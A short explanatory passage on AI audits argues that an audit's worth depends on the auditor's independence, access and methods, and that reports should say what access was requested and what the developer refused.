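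Readers also need to know who carried out the audit. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) argues that an audit's value depends on the auditor's independence, access and methods, and suggests calling a product team's check of its own work an evaluation rather than an audit. Independence and access can be hard to combine. A developer's own staff can read every weight but may have reasons to overlook a fault. The dermatology researchers were free to publish whatever they found, but they could not get the weights of the latest ModelDerm. An audit report should therefore state what access the auditor requested and what the developer refused.
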